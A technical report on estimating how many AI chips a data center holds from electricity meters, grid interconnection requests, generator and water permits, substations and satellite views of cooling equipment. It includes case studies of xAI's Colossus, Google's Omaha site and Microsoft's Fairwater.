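Some data centers generate some or all of their power on the customer's side of the utility's meter (behind-the-meter generation), so the meter records only what the site takes from the grid. If a site uses 100 MW and its gas turbines supply 70 MW, the meter shows 30 MW, and a chip count based on that reading would be less than a third of the true number. A site with no grid connection would not appear in the utility's records.

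This is becoming more common in the United States. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge with the federal government to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office. The pledge also allows for new power plants that deliver through the grid, and a meter at the data center would still record their electricity. But the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, says companies are supplying themselves in several ways and that many are pursuing natural gas.

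On-site generation can make a ceiling based on metered electricity too low. The Irish figures above therefore apply only to chips that run on metered electricity. A floor is safer, because on-site generation can only add to the chips known to be running on grid power. To correct the ceiling, an analyst has to add the output of the site's own generators. The EIA asks operators about this directly in its pilots, but an outsider usually has to start from the generators' permits, which show their maximum output.

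## How hard the chips work: training, inference and idling

To convert metered electricity into a chip count, an analyst needs to know each chip's average power draw, which depends on the work it does. Training builds an AI model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting it. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. A large training job can keep thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks. Inference servers often sit idle between requests, but they still draw power. The same meter reading can therefore come from fewer training chips or more inference chips.

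### Average draw per chip

The Berkeley laboratory's model, described earlier, averages a server's operational and idle power, weighted by utilization. For AI servers, it calculates operational and idle power as fractions of rated power.

A server's rated power is the maximum listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The operational fraction is the share of rated power it draws while working, and the idle fraction is the share it draws while waiting. Smith and colleagues keep the operational fraction of 70% that Shehabi and colleagues chose for the 2024 edition, and set the idle fraction at 20%. They assume a utilization of 80% for training servers and, by 2030, 20% for inference servers.

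With these values, a training server averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of its rated power, and an inference server averages 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30%. The same power reading is therefore consistent with twice as many inference chips as training chips. A simpler model, in which a working server draws its full rated power, would give 84% and 36%, a 2.3-fold difference. The twofold figure is better supported because AI servers rarely reach their rated power even when busy.

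The table shows how many B200s in GB200 racks would fit a site whose IT equipment averaged 50 MW over a year. It assumes that networking and storage power rises and falls with the chips' power. Networking and storage equipment probably draws power more evenly than that, so the counts in the lower rows are a little high.

| How the servers are used | Average share of rated power | B200s |
|---|---|---|
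| Training, reference values | 60% | 40,000 |
| Inference, 20% utilization, idling at 50% of rated power | 54% | 44,000 |
| Inference, 30% utilization, idling at 30% | 42% | 57,000 |
| Inference, reference values for 2030 | 30% | 80,000 |
| Idle all year at 20% | 20% | 120,000 |

At the reference values, an inference server uses more than half of its energy while idle, so its average power depends heavily on how much it draws when idle. The reference value for idle draw, 20% of rated power, comes from Brookhaven National Laboratory, where a server with eight H100s idled at about 18%. But industry experts told Smith and colleagues that commercial operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster, which could raise idle draw to 50%. A hardware architect at a chip company supported the 20% figure, though it may not hold once customers run the machines. If idle draw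 is 50%, inference servers use almost as much power as training servers, and an analyst hardly needs to know which kind a site has.

Utilization is also poorly known. The 2024 edition assumed 40% for inference. Smith and colleagues lowered that estimate after several experts said operators buy enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. They add that little measured data exists to confirm either figure.

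The evidence for the operational fraction is better. Shehabi and colleagues compiled measurements from servers with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kW. When 64 of these servers trained a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, each averaged 7.67 kW, or 75% of its rating. Servers running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model drew 7.73 kW each when 8 were used, but only 5.92 kW each in a run of about two minutes on 64. A single server running an image-recognition model averaged 4.6 kW. The highest reading in the set was 8.76 kW, 86% of the rating. For future years, Shehabi and colleagues varied the operational fraction from 60 to 80% and training utilization from 75 to 85%, which together put a training server's average between 50 and 71% of its rated power.

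### More electricity from the same equipment

Smith and colleagues' projection of American consumption in 2030 rose 20.6%, from 649 to 782 TWh, when they raised both idle power and inference utilization to 30% and kept the installed equipment the same. The extra 133 TWh averages 15 GW over the year, about two-thirds of what all American data centers used in 2024.

The average power draw of AI servers rose about 28%, more than the total, because the scenario left ordinary servers and storage unchanged. An analyst who applied the reference values to the higher consumption would count nearly 30% too many AI servers. By comparison, cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowered the projected total by 10.8%, and shortening the chips' life from five years to four lowered it by 9.1%. The chips' workload can therefore affect national consumption more than a sizable change in their number.

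Data centers need the same grid capacity in both inference scenarios, because their owners install the same equipment and only use it more in one than in the other. This is an advantage of capacity records over meter readings.

### Power limits set by the operator

Capacity records have a related weakness, because operators can set chips to draw less than their TDP. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 150 MW of planned IT power. At 2,088 watts per chip, the figure used so far for a B200 and its share of the other IT equipment, the site would hold about 72,000 chips. Meta installed 83,000, or 16% more.

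Meta's engineers projected that lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%. The saved power could run more chips, so the site would do 9% more work overall. They planned for a limit of 960 watts and raised it to 1,020 after measuring the finished site. They also cut each rack's power allowance by about 10%, since its components are unlikely to reach peak power at the same time.

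Meta's site has 1.81 kW of planned IT power per chip, so a ceiling on the number of installed B200s should use that figure or a lower one instead of 2.088 kW. Some of a site's power also goes unused. At Meta's site, the uneven spread of racks across the electrical switchboards made 5 to 10% of the power unusable.

Operators can probably run even more chips on the same power supply when the chips do inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on cloud servers by Patel and colleagues. In that research, training left only about 3% of the available power unused at peak times, because all the servers peaked together, while inference left about 21%. With Patel and colleagues' control system, operators could add about 30% more capacity to an inference cluster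 on the same supply.

### Comparison with Epoch AI's 60 to 80%

Epoch AI estimates that the large AI sites it covers use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. Smith and colleagues' assumptions lead to a much lower figure for all American AI servers. They expect training to take 20% of AI server power in 2030, which implies that servers would average 32% utilization and draw 36% of their rated power.

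Cooling widens this gap, because Epoch AI's capacity figure includes the cooling needed on the hottest days. If a site has a peak PUE of 1.2 and an annual PUE of 1.1, running at 60 to 80% of facility capacity equals 65 to 87% of IT capacity.

One likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. A site's capacity can be well below the combined rated power of its servers. Meta allotted 49.2 kW to each rack of 36 chips, although the rack's components could together draw 72.1 kW. A rack that averaged 36% of that maximum would use 53% of its allotment, and one that averaged 60% would use 88%. This explanation fails if the estimator calculated capacity by multiplying the number of chips by TDP, which Epoch AI notes assumes every chip is running at full utilization.

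The two estimates also cover different equipment. Epoch AI follows the largest AI sites, where long training jobs are more common. Smith and colleagues include every AI server in the country, including those with two GPUs or none.

Finally, the laboratory's figure for inference utilization may be too low for companies that are short of chips. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that Google claimed "100% utilization" for eight-year-old TPUs. Google may have meant only that all of them were in use, not that they were running at full speed.

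Epoch AI's range is the better starting point for a large site built for AI, because the laboratory's low figures for inference are based on expert opinion and describe a national average. Assuming the highest plausible power draw per chip gives a minimum chip count, and assuming the lowest gives a maximum.

### How power varies during training

A site's load curve, the record of its power over time, may help an analyst work out which kind of work the site does, which could narrow the range. Training repeats a short cycle called an iteration. The chips first calculate separately, at close to their TDP, and then exchange results, when their power can fall almost to idle. The chips wait for one another, so power rises and falls across the whole site at once.

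*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) gives power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. Most of the variation came at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warn that such swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts and damage power plants if they occur at a generator's natural frequency.

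The size of the swings depends on the number of chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s, or 2,000 servers of eight chips. If each server fell from about 8.4 kW, a typical measured peak, to an idle 1.8 kW, the site's power would drop by 13 MW. A swing's size also gives a minimum number of chips. An H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, so its power cannot swing by more than 8.4 kW above idle. A repeated 13 MW swing at a site with only H100s therefore implies at least 12,000 chips in the job. This minimum does not depend on an assumption about utilization.

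Longer dips occur at checkpoints, when the chips pause to save a copy of the model. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) recorded one during the training of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, when the GPU's current fell suddenly from its peak to near idle. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can lose 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. It reports that these drops can happen every few seconds, at the end of an iteration, and every few minutes, at checkpoints, restarts and faults. The 95% figure probably describes the chips alone, since a whole H100 server still draws about 18% of its rated power when idle.

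Operators increasingly smooth these swings to protect the grid. Meta runs software that keeps the chips drawing power during the pauses, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses from the load of an entire group of data centers while reducing performance by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company uses on real training jobs. Nvidia has built a minimum power setting into the GB200. A steady load is therefore not evidence against training at a site.

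Smoothing also affects the estimated chip count, because it raises the average power draw. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum power draw of 90% of TDP for a job they had recorded, its energy use rose by 10.5%. An analyst who didn't know about this minimum would overcount the chips by about that much.

### How power varies during inference

*From Servers to Sites* (2026) distinguishes three states of an inference server: processing a user's prompt, which takes the most power, generating the answer, which takes less, and idling. Requests reach different servers at different times, so these changes in power draw partly cancel out across a site. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) confirms that inference does not produce the repeated power swings that training does.

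A site that serves people in a few time zones should instead draw more power in the busy hours and less at night. There is little published evidence for this. Vercellino and colleagues list several public records of inference traffic, including one from Microsoft's cloud with more than 44 million requests over nine days, but these contain little about power. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a new set of power measurements, also notes the lack of open data linking AI work to detailed power readings.

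Idle power also affects how visible a daily cycle would be. If a server draws 70% of its rated power when busy and 20% when idle, its power draw could vary by a factor of 3.5 over the day. If it idled at 50%, the factor would be only 1.4. Overnight work, such as processing stored documents, would reduce the variation further.

### Whether a load curve can tell them apart

Annual and monthly electricity totals don't show what kind of work the chips are doing, but the 15- or 30-minute readings from an ordinary utility meter give some indication. A strong daily cycle suggests inference, and a load that stays high for weeks and then drops suddenly suggests that a training job has ended. However, a busy inference site can also have a flat load, as can several other industries. The power cycle of each training iteration isn't visible in these readings, because a 15-minute average covers about 900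 one-second iterations.

Faster meters could do much better. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the load of a data center in which either one training job or an inference service had 90% of the AI computing power. They searched each five-minute record for a regular beat of about one cycle per second. Real training iterations speed up and slow down as chips overheat or networks become congested, so their method follows the beat as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of the training runs, while the detection rate of a test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 59% with slight drift.

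This required at least two readings per second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading per second, the signal was lost. Even operators' own records may be too coarse, since the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second and log them only every few seconds. A slower meter might still detect checkpoints, or jobs whose iterations last tens of seconds.

Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of the inference records would trigger a false alarm. At that rate, a site doing only inference would produce about three false alarms a day, so an inspector should look for a signal that persists. The method detects any regular cycle, including those produced by some power-control equipment. All the data were simulated, and the main test included no smoothing between the chips and the meter. The results show that detection is feasible at an unsmoothed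 site, but the success rate at real sites could be much lower.

One training job can also run across several campuses. Their power use should then rise and fall together, even when they connect to different substations. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looks for this pattern in readings that grid operators already collect. A match would suggest that the campuses were training a model together, which is difficult to tell from any one meter.

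The clearest results come from measuring a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. An inspector with access to the servers could use such a probe, but could also count the chips directly.

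## Grid requests, generator permits and substations

Before a large data center uses any electricity, its developer usually has to request a grid connection and apply for generator, building and water permits. These documents can appear years before the chips arrive, and unlike meter readings, they don't depend on how heavily the chips are used. But they describe plans, and developers tend to request more power than they end up using.

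### What an interconnection request measures

The interconnection request is often the earliest record. It gives the site's interconnection capacity, the maximum power the developer wants the grid operator to be able to supply. Smith and colleagues explain that this covers the whole facility, including cooling, plus design margins. Nameplate capacity is the IT load the site's electrical equipment can serve. "Power capacity" can mean either, so an analyst has to check which one a document gives. At a peak PUE of 1.2, confusing the two would change a chip count by up to 20%.

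Sites use less power than they request, partly because operators want enough spare equipment to keep the servers running while part of the supply is down for maintenance. Operators also request power for the finished campus, although its buildings may open one at a time over several years. Some requests never lead to a building. A developer can ask for power in several places and build only where the connection comes soonest, and speculators may file requests for projects that have no financing.

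Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about 50% of their interconnection capacity on average. They attribute this to redundancy and maintenance, but warn that the 50% figure is poorly documented. They used it to convert their electricity forecast into grid capacity. In their main scenario, American data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. At 50% use, they would need 148 GW of interconnection capacity.

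Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites use an average of 60 to 80% of their facility capacity. This is compatible with the 50% figure if facility capacity is typically 63 to 83% of interconnection capacity, with the rest left as a margin.

### Requested and actual load in Texas

Some of the best public evidence on how much of their requested power data centers use comes from ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. ERCOT therefore counts only that share of a new data center's request. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) gives what are probably the underlying figures. The data centers had approval for 2,805 MW, and their highest observed load was 1,397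 MW.

ERCOT's figure is not directly comparable with the Berkeley laboratory's 50%, because ERCOT used the highest load and the laboratory used the average over a year. If the Texas sites peaked at half their approved power, their average use was lower than half. Some had also opened only recently and were probably still filling up, so the share of approved power they use may rise over time.

ERCOT applies a further discount when a request is based on a letter from a utility executive, which may cover customers who have not signed an agreement. It counts 55.4% of such load, because that share of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025. Data centers get both discounts, so in an example from ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), a 100 MW request counts as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, this reduces the estimated number of B200s from 40,000 to 11,000.

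That probably underestimates what developers eventually build. New large loads in Texas started about 220 days late on average, so some of the load missing in February 2025 may only have been delayed. ERCOT also moves the opening date of every new large load back by 180 days, which partly counts the same delays twice. The discount is an average, so it suits a total for many sites but not a single project, which a developer may complete in full or abandon.

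Requests have since grown far beyond what developers could build soon. ERCOT (2026) reports that in April 2026 it had applications for 445.8 GW by 2033 and had received no studies for 321 GW of this. The record demand on its whole grid is 85.5 GW. The applications total about 15 times the power that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that data centers account for nearly 90% of the requests. A company could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

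### Contracts and load in Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest data center market, and the market's main utility, Dominion Energy, has collected detailed meter data on its data center customers since 2013. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, described the company's contracts in a letter to the regional grid operator, PJM. A customer that controls a site can pay a $250,000 deposit for an engineering study and then withdraw. Once it signs a construction contract, it has to repay Dominion's costs if it cancels. Dominion installs a meter only after the customer signs a service contract.

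In July 2025, customers had contracts for 47 GW. Of this, 30.1 GW was for engineering studies, 7.1 GW was under construction and 9.8 GW was already connected. Dominion's data centers had a peak load of 4 GW in 2025, and the company expects this to reach 16.6 GW by 2046.

These figures are easy to confuse. Tucker (2026), in *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale*, gives Dominion's "total demand from data centers" as 53.8 GW, but that is the total under contract, about 13 times the 2025 peak load.

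The table compares approved or contracted power with the highest load. Its second row comes from ERCOT (2026) and covers all kinds of large loads, some of which had permission to switch on but had not yet done so.

| Sites | Approved or contracted | Highest load | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas data centers, February 2025 | 2.8 GW | 1.4 GW | 50% |
| Texas large loads, June 2026 | 8.9 GW | 4.0 GW | 44% |
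| Virginia data centers, connected contracts, 2025 | 9.8 GW | 4 GW | 41% |
| Virginia data centers, all contracts, 2025 | 47 GW | 4 GW | 9% |

Average use in Virginia is also below the Berkeley laboratory's 50%. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, forecast a billing demand of 4.2 GW for 2025 and put the industry's load factor, the ratio of average to peak load, at about 90%. This implies an average load of 3.8 GW, or 39% of the connected capacity. If the same share applied nationally, the laboratory's forecast for 2030 would require about 190 GW of interconnection capacity instead of 148 GW.

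A connected site without its own generation can draw at most its full interconnection capacity. Unless there is evidence about the site itself, a reasonable best estimate of its peak load is 40 to 50% of that capacity. Grid requests can't provide a minimum chip count, because a developer can file one without owning any chips.

### New rules in 2026

Texas changed its rules in 2026 to separate serious projects from speculative ones. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time. Under Batch Zero, which the state's utility regulator approved in June, it studies projects of 75 MW or more together. Mature, fully studied projects count as "base load" and receive all the power they asked for (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT then works out how much it can supply to less advanced projects and defers the rest to a later batch.

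*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that requests for about 205 GW were eligible by late July, including about 65 GW as base load. ERCOT excluded requests for 274 GW because they had no qualifying study, and requests for 20 GW because the developers had not submitted a technical model of the load.

The new process also changed the state's load forecast. Utilities' data had put peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, which few people in the industry found credible. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT offered to correct the forecast using either past completion rates or the results of Batch Zero. The regulator chose Batch Zero's base load.

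ERCOT also plans to allocate megawatts to each project for every year from 2028 to 2032. If it publishes these schedules by project, analysts can see the planned ramp-up, which a single requested figure leaves out.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose grid access if they don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. Ownership records could help expose duplicate requests from the same developer. The grid operator, ERCOT, plans to report on December 10 which projects qualify for Batch Zero, and every project is on hold until then, according to the financial information company Octus. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that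 officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's load forecast.

Federal regulators concluded in June that most grid operators' rules for large loads were inadequate and told them to write new ones for their own regions. Stricter rules should remove many speculative requests, so developers will probably build a larger share of the projects that remain. A discount based on old Texas requests could then be too large.

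### Generator permits

Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to supply the site's peak load if the grid fails, so their total capacity, minus any spares, gives an estimate of facility power.

Suppose a permit allows 50 generators of 3 MW each, or 150 MW in total. If the operator needs 40 of them to run the site and keeps 10 as spares, the facility power is 120 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is enough for about 48,000 B200s. An analyst who didn't subtract the spares would estimate about 60,000.

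This method fails when an operator backs up only part of the site. If those 40 generators covered half the load, the facility power would be 240 MW, enough for 96,000 chips. Epoch AI notes that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training job can restart from its last checkpoint, so an outage does less damage than it would to a bank's servers. Generator capacity is therefore an upper limit on facility power only if other evidence shows that the operator has backed up the whole site.

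Gas turbines also need air permits, but they may be the site's main supply, a backup or a temporary source until the grid connection is ready. Adding backup turbines to the interconnection capacity would count the same power twice, while leaving out turbines that run alongside the grid supply would make the ceiling too low. A permit for either kind of generator covers what an operator may install, so it is a poor guide if the operator's plans change.

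### Building, water and tax records

Permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Blueprints show floor area, which is a weak guide to power use because AI racks draw much more power than ordinary ones. Developers may also stop construction before they complete the plan. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

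Some permits give the flow of cooling water, and others cover annual water consumption. Flow is easier to convert into power, because consumption depends on the weather and the cooling system. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, a permit document gives a flow capacity of 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule of thumb is that every 3 gallons per minute can carry away about 4.4 kW of heat, so the building's cooling towers can remove about 212 MW. Like other measures of cooling capacity, this figure lies between IT power and facility power.

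Tax agreements often state how much a developer will invest. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per GW of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land. A $3 billion investment would imply about 79 MW of IT power if it includes the servers, or 250 MW if it doesn't. The amount may also be the minimum for receiving the tax break, and if so, the site could grow well beyond it.

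### Substations and the Colossus case

A large data center usually needs a substation nearby, where transformers lower the voltage of the grid supply. Open-air substations are visible in satellite images, but their capacity is hard to judge from above, and a substation next to a data center may serve other customers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public records with satellite images of Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation, about the same size as the 150 MW one. The Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which would bring the total to 308 MW.

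In May 2025, the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had requested another 150 MW, and another substation was under construction to supply it. This would bring the total to 300 MW, within 3% of the inferred figure.

The Federation takes the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that exact estimates from images may not be feasible. But 142 MW may be the amount that brought xAI's supply to the agreed 150 MW, and the substation might have been able to supply more. A bigger limitation is that the estimate depended on the utility's labels. Without them, an analyst could have counted three substations but would have had much less basis for estimating their power.

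The grid also supplied only part of the power. In 2024, xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation, but photographs from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The October image shows 12. An analyst relying on the permits in spring would have missed 20 turbines, and one still using the spring photographs in October would have counted 23 too many. To estimate power from either count, an analyst would also need the turbines' ratings and the number that were running.

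Epoch AI's calculations from the site's cooling equipment gave another estimate of about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation considers consistent with an expected capacity of 300 MW. This is weak confirmation, because the range would fit many other capacities equally well. If the 300 MW covers only the grid supply, it also leaves out power from the turbines, which would add to the cooling load.

The Federation gives the site's capacity as 200,000 GPUs. If they were all H100s running at full load, they would need about 407 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. The 300 MW from the grid would supply only 147,000 of them. The turbines could make up the difference, or the chips could draw less than their rated power. The cooling range corresponds to 98,000 to 246,000 H100s, which is consistent with the company's number but can't confirm it.

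### Where permits are not public

Some local governments don't put permits online, even in the United States, and access varies more widely abroad. Where analysts can't get permits, they have to rely mainly on satellite images and company statements.

Images can still show rows of backup generators, but an analyst has to guess their rating from similar equipment elsewhere. If 50 visible generators could be 2 MW or 3 MW models, their total capacity could be 100 or 150 MW, before allowing for spares or partial backup. Substations are also less useful, because in China they are often inside rectangular buildings with only the cables visible, and operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may put them indoors to control their temperature.

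Company statements can fill some of the gaps. Khazna, a data center company in the Emirates, announced that its site in Ajman would have 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. Satellite images can show whether the building is large enough for 20 halls, but the 5 MW per hall is the company's own figure. A site's growth is also harder to predict without permits, especially before construction starts.

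## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that IT equipment uses becomes heat, so a building with 50 MW of IT equipment at full load needs a cooling plant that can remove at least 50 MW of heat. If an analyst can estimate the plant's capacity from a satellite image, that gives an approximate upper limit on the power of the IT equipment inside. Like a permitted capacity, this limit doesn't depend on how heavily the chips are used, but unlike a permit, it is based on cooling equipment that is already installed. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about power and finds cooling a useful clue.

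### What the equipment looks like from above

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three loops that carry heat out of a typical large data center. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the racks. The second takes it to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that keeps the loop's water cold. The third carries it to outdoor equipment, which releases it into the air. An analyst can usually see only this last stage. According to *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026), "liquid cooled" describes only how heat leaves the servers, not how it leaves the building. An analyst therefore can't infer which equipment to expect outside from a company's announcement that a site uses liquid cooling.

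There are four main types:

| Equipment | How it releases heat | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Warm water falls through rising air, and some of it evaporates | Rectangular blocks with a few large round fans |
| Air-cooled chiller | A refrigeration machine and its fans share one outdoor unit | Boxes in neat rows, each with many small fans |
| Dry cooler | Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes of warm water or a water-glycol mixture | Banks of fans, which can resemble cooling towers if the fans are large |
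| Air-cooled condenser | Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes of hot refrigerant | Much like a dry cooler |

Evaporation absorbs a lot of heat, so a cooling tower can reject several times as much heat per fan as equipment that relies on air alone. Identifying the type of equipment is therefore the most important step in the estimate, and it can be difficult. The Federation of American Scientists found that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinguishable only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. Some sites, such as xAI's Colossus, have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to estimate each group separately. Other equipment combines the two methods, such as dry coolers that spray water into the incoming air on hot days.

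### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI has built a model that estimates power from the features of cooling equipment. The analyst identifies the type of equipment and counts the units and the fans on each one. For a cooling tower, the analyst also measures the diameter of the fans. The model can also use the floor space that a unit takes up.

The model then predicts how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression, which fits a curve to data, to relate their capacity to features that are visible from above. For air-cooled chillers, the main relationship is between capacity and the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. The analyst then calculates IT power:

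IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, and it should be between 1 and the peak PUE. If the peak PUE is 1.2, choosing the wrong value in that range would change the result by at most 20%.

Suppose a site has 50 chillers that can each remove 2 MW, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. The site would have 91 MW of IT power, enough for about 44,000 B200s at full load.

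### Google's buildings in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. Epoch AI gives the model's result as 210.5 MW, within 1% of the 212 MW calculated earlier for one building from the permitted water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. That calculation used the cooling tower ton, a unit equal to 4,396 watts of heat, or 3 gallons per minute of flow. However, the permitted flow covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, or sections with their own fans, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute, which gives 144,480 for all 28 cells. The seven towers at one building therefore handle 72,240 gallons per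 minute, or about 106 MW of heat, half the earlier figure.

Epoch AI's current estimate, in *Google Omaha* (2026), is 79 MW of IT power for each building, or 158 MW for the pair. This fits the two-building reading, because a single building with 210.5 MW of cooling would normally have much more than 79 MW of IT power.

The backup generators are consistent with this estimate. NDEE lists 41 large emergency engines at Building 1, which together can burn about 296 MW of fuel. If they convert 40% of that energy to electricity, a typical efficiency for large diesel generators, they can supply about 119 MW, which is too little for a building that needs 200 MW. A building with 79 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 would need 95 MW, leaving some generators as spares.

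The 106 MW of cooling is still a third more than the 79 MW of IT power, partly because of the unit. An ordinary ton of cooling is about 3,520 watts, based on Masanet's conversion of 284 tons per megawatt. A cooling tower ton is 25% larger because the tower also has to remove the heat that a chiller's compressor adds. Excluding that extra heat, the towers at one building could remove about 85 MW from indoors, 7% more than the estimated IT power.

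Permits can also show cooling equipment before it is built. The Omaha fact sheet is for an operating permit, which omits generators Google has not yet installed. The earlier construction permit allowed about twice as many generators. In July 2026, the state proposed to permit another 24 cooling towers of two cells each, according to a notice on the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* page, named after the permit holder. If each new tower served as much IT power as each existing one, the 24 towers would serve about 271 MW. Epoch AI expects 237 MW from the site's third, fourth and fifth buildings combined, so the two figures are close if the notice covers all three.

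### How accurate the model is

Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat at different operating points. One reason is fan speed, which can't be determined from a satellite image.

Epoch AI has not seen errors this large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates for them as near-perfect. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips.

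The model is probably less accurate at new sites than this range indicates. The largest error was originally greater, and Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. Some of the reference values are estimates, and the two true capacities are too few to show how the model performs across climates and types of equipment. If Omaha is one of the two, as Epoch AI's comparison suggests, the model matches its true capacity only if the 210.5 MW estimate is for 14 towers.

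In a further analysis, Epoch AI gives a wider margin and expects 80% of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table applies each error range to a site with an estimated 100 MW of IT power, enough to run about 48,000 B200s.

| Error range | True IT power | B200s at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions at 77 to 118% of the true value | 85 to 130 MW | 41,000 to 62,000 |
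| Within a factor of 1.4, expected 80% of the time | 71 to 140 MW | 34,000 to 67,000 |
| Within a factor of 2, from product specifications | 50 to 200 MW | 24,000 to 96,000 |

The factor of 1.4 is the most reasonable margin when the analyst is confident about the type of equipment, though one estimate in five would still fall outside it. This range is much wider than the 15% difference between Epoch AI's two default PUEs, so uncertainty about the capacity of the fans affects a cooling-based chip count more than uncertainty about the building's efficiency.

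### Fairwater and the wrong type of fan

The model's largest known error came from misidentified equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the site's fans belonged to air-cooled condensers.

According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), hot water flows to cooling "fins" on each side of the data center, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) in diameter, cool it before it returns. More than 90% of the site's capacity uses this closed system, which loses no water to evaporation. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, calls the equipment closed-loop dry coolers. That fits Microsoft's description better than air-cooled condensers, since the pipes carry water. Neither type evaporates water,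 which is what matters for a power estimate. The fans are larger than those on Google's cooling towers, so their size alone would have wrongly suggested cooling towers.

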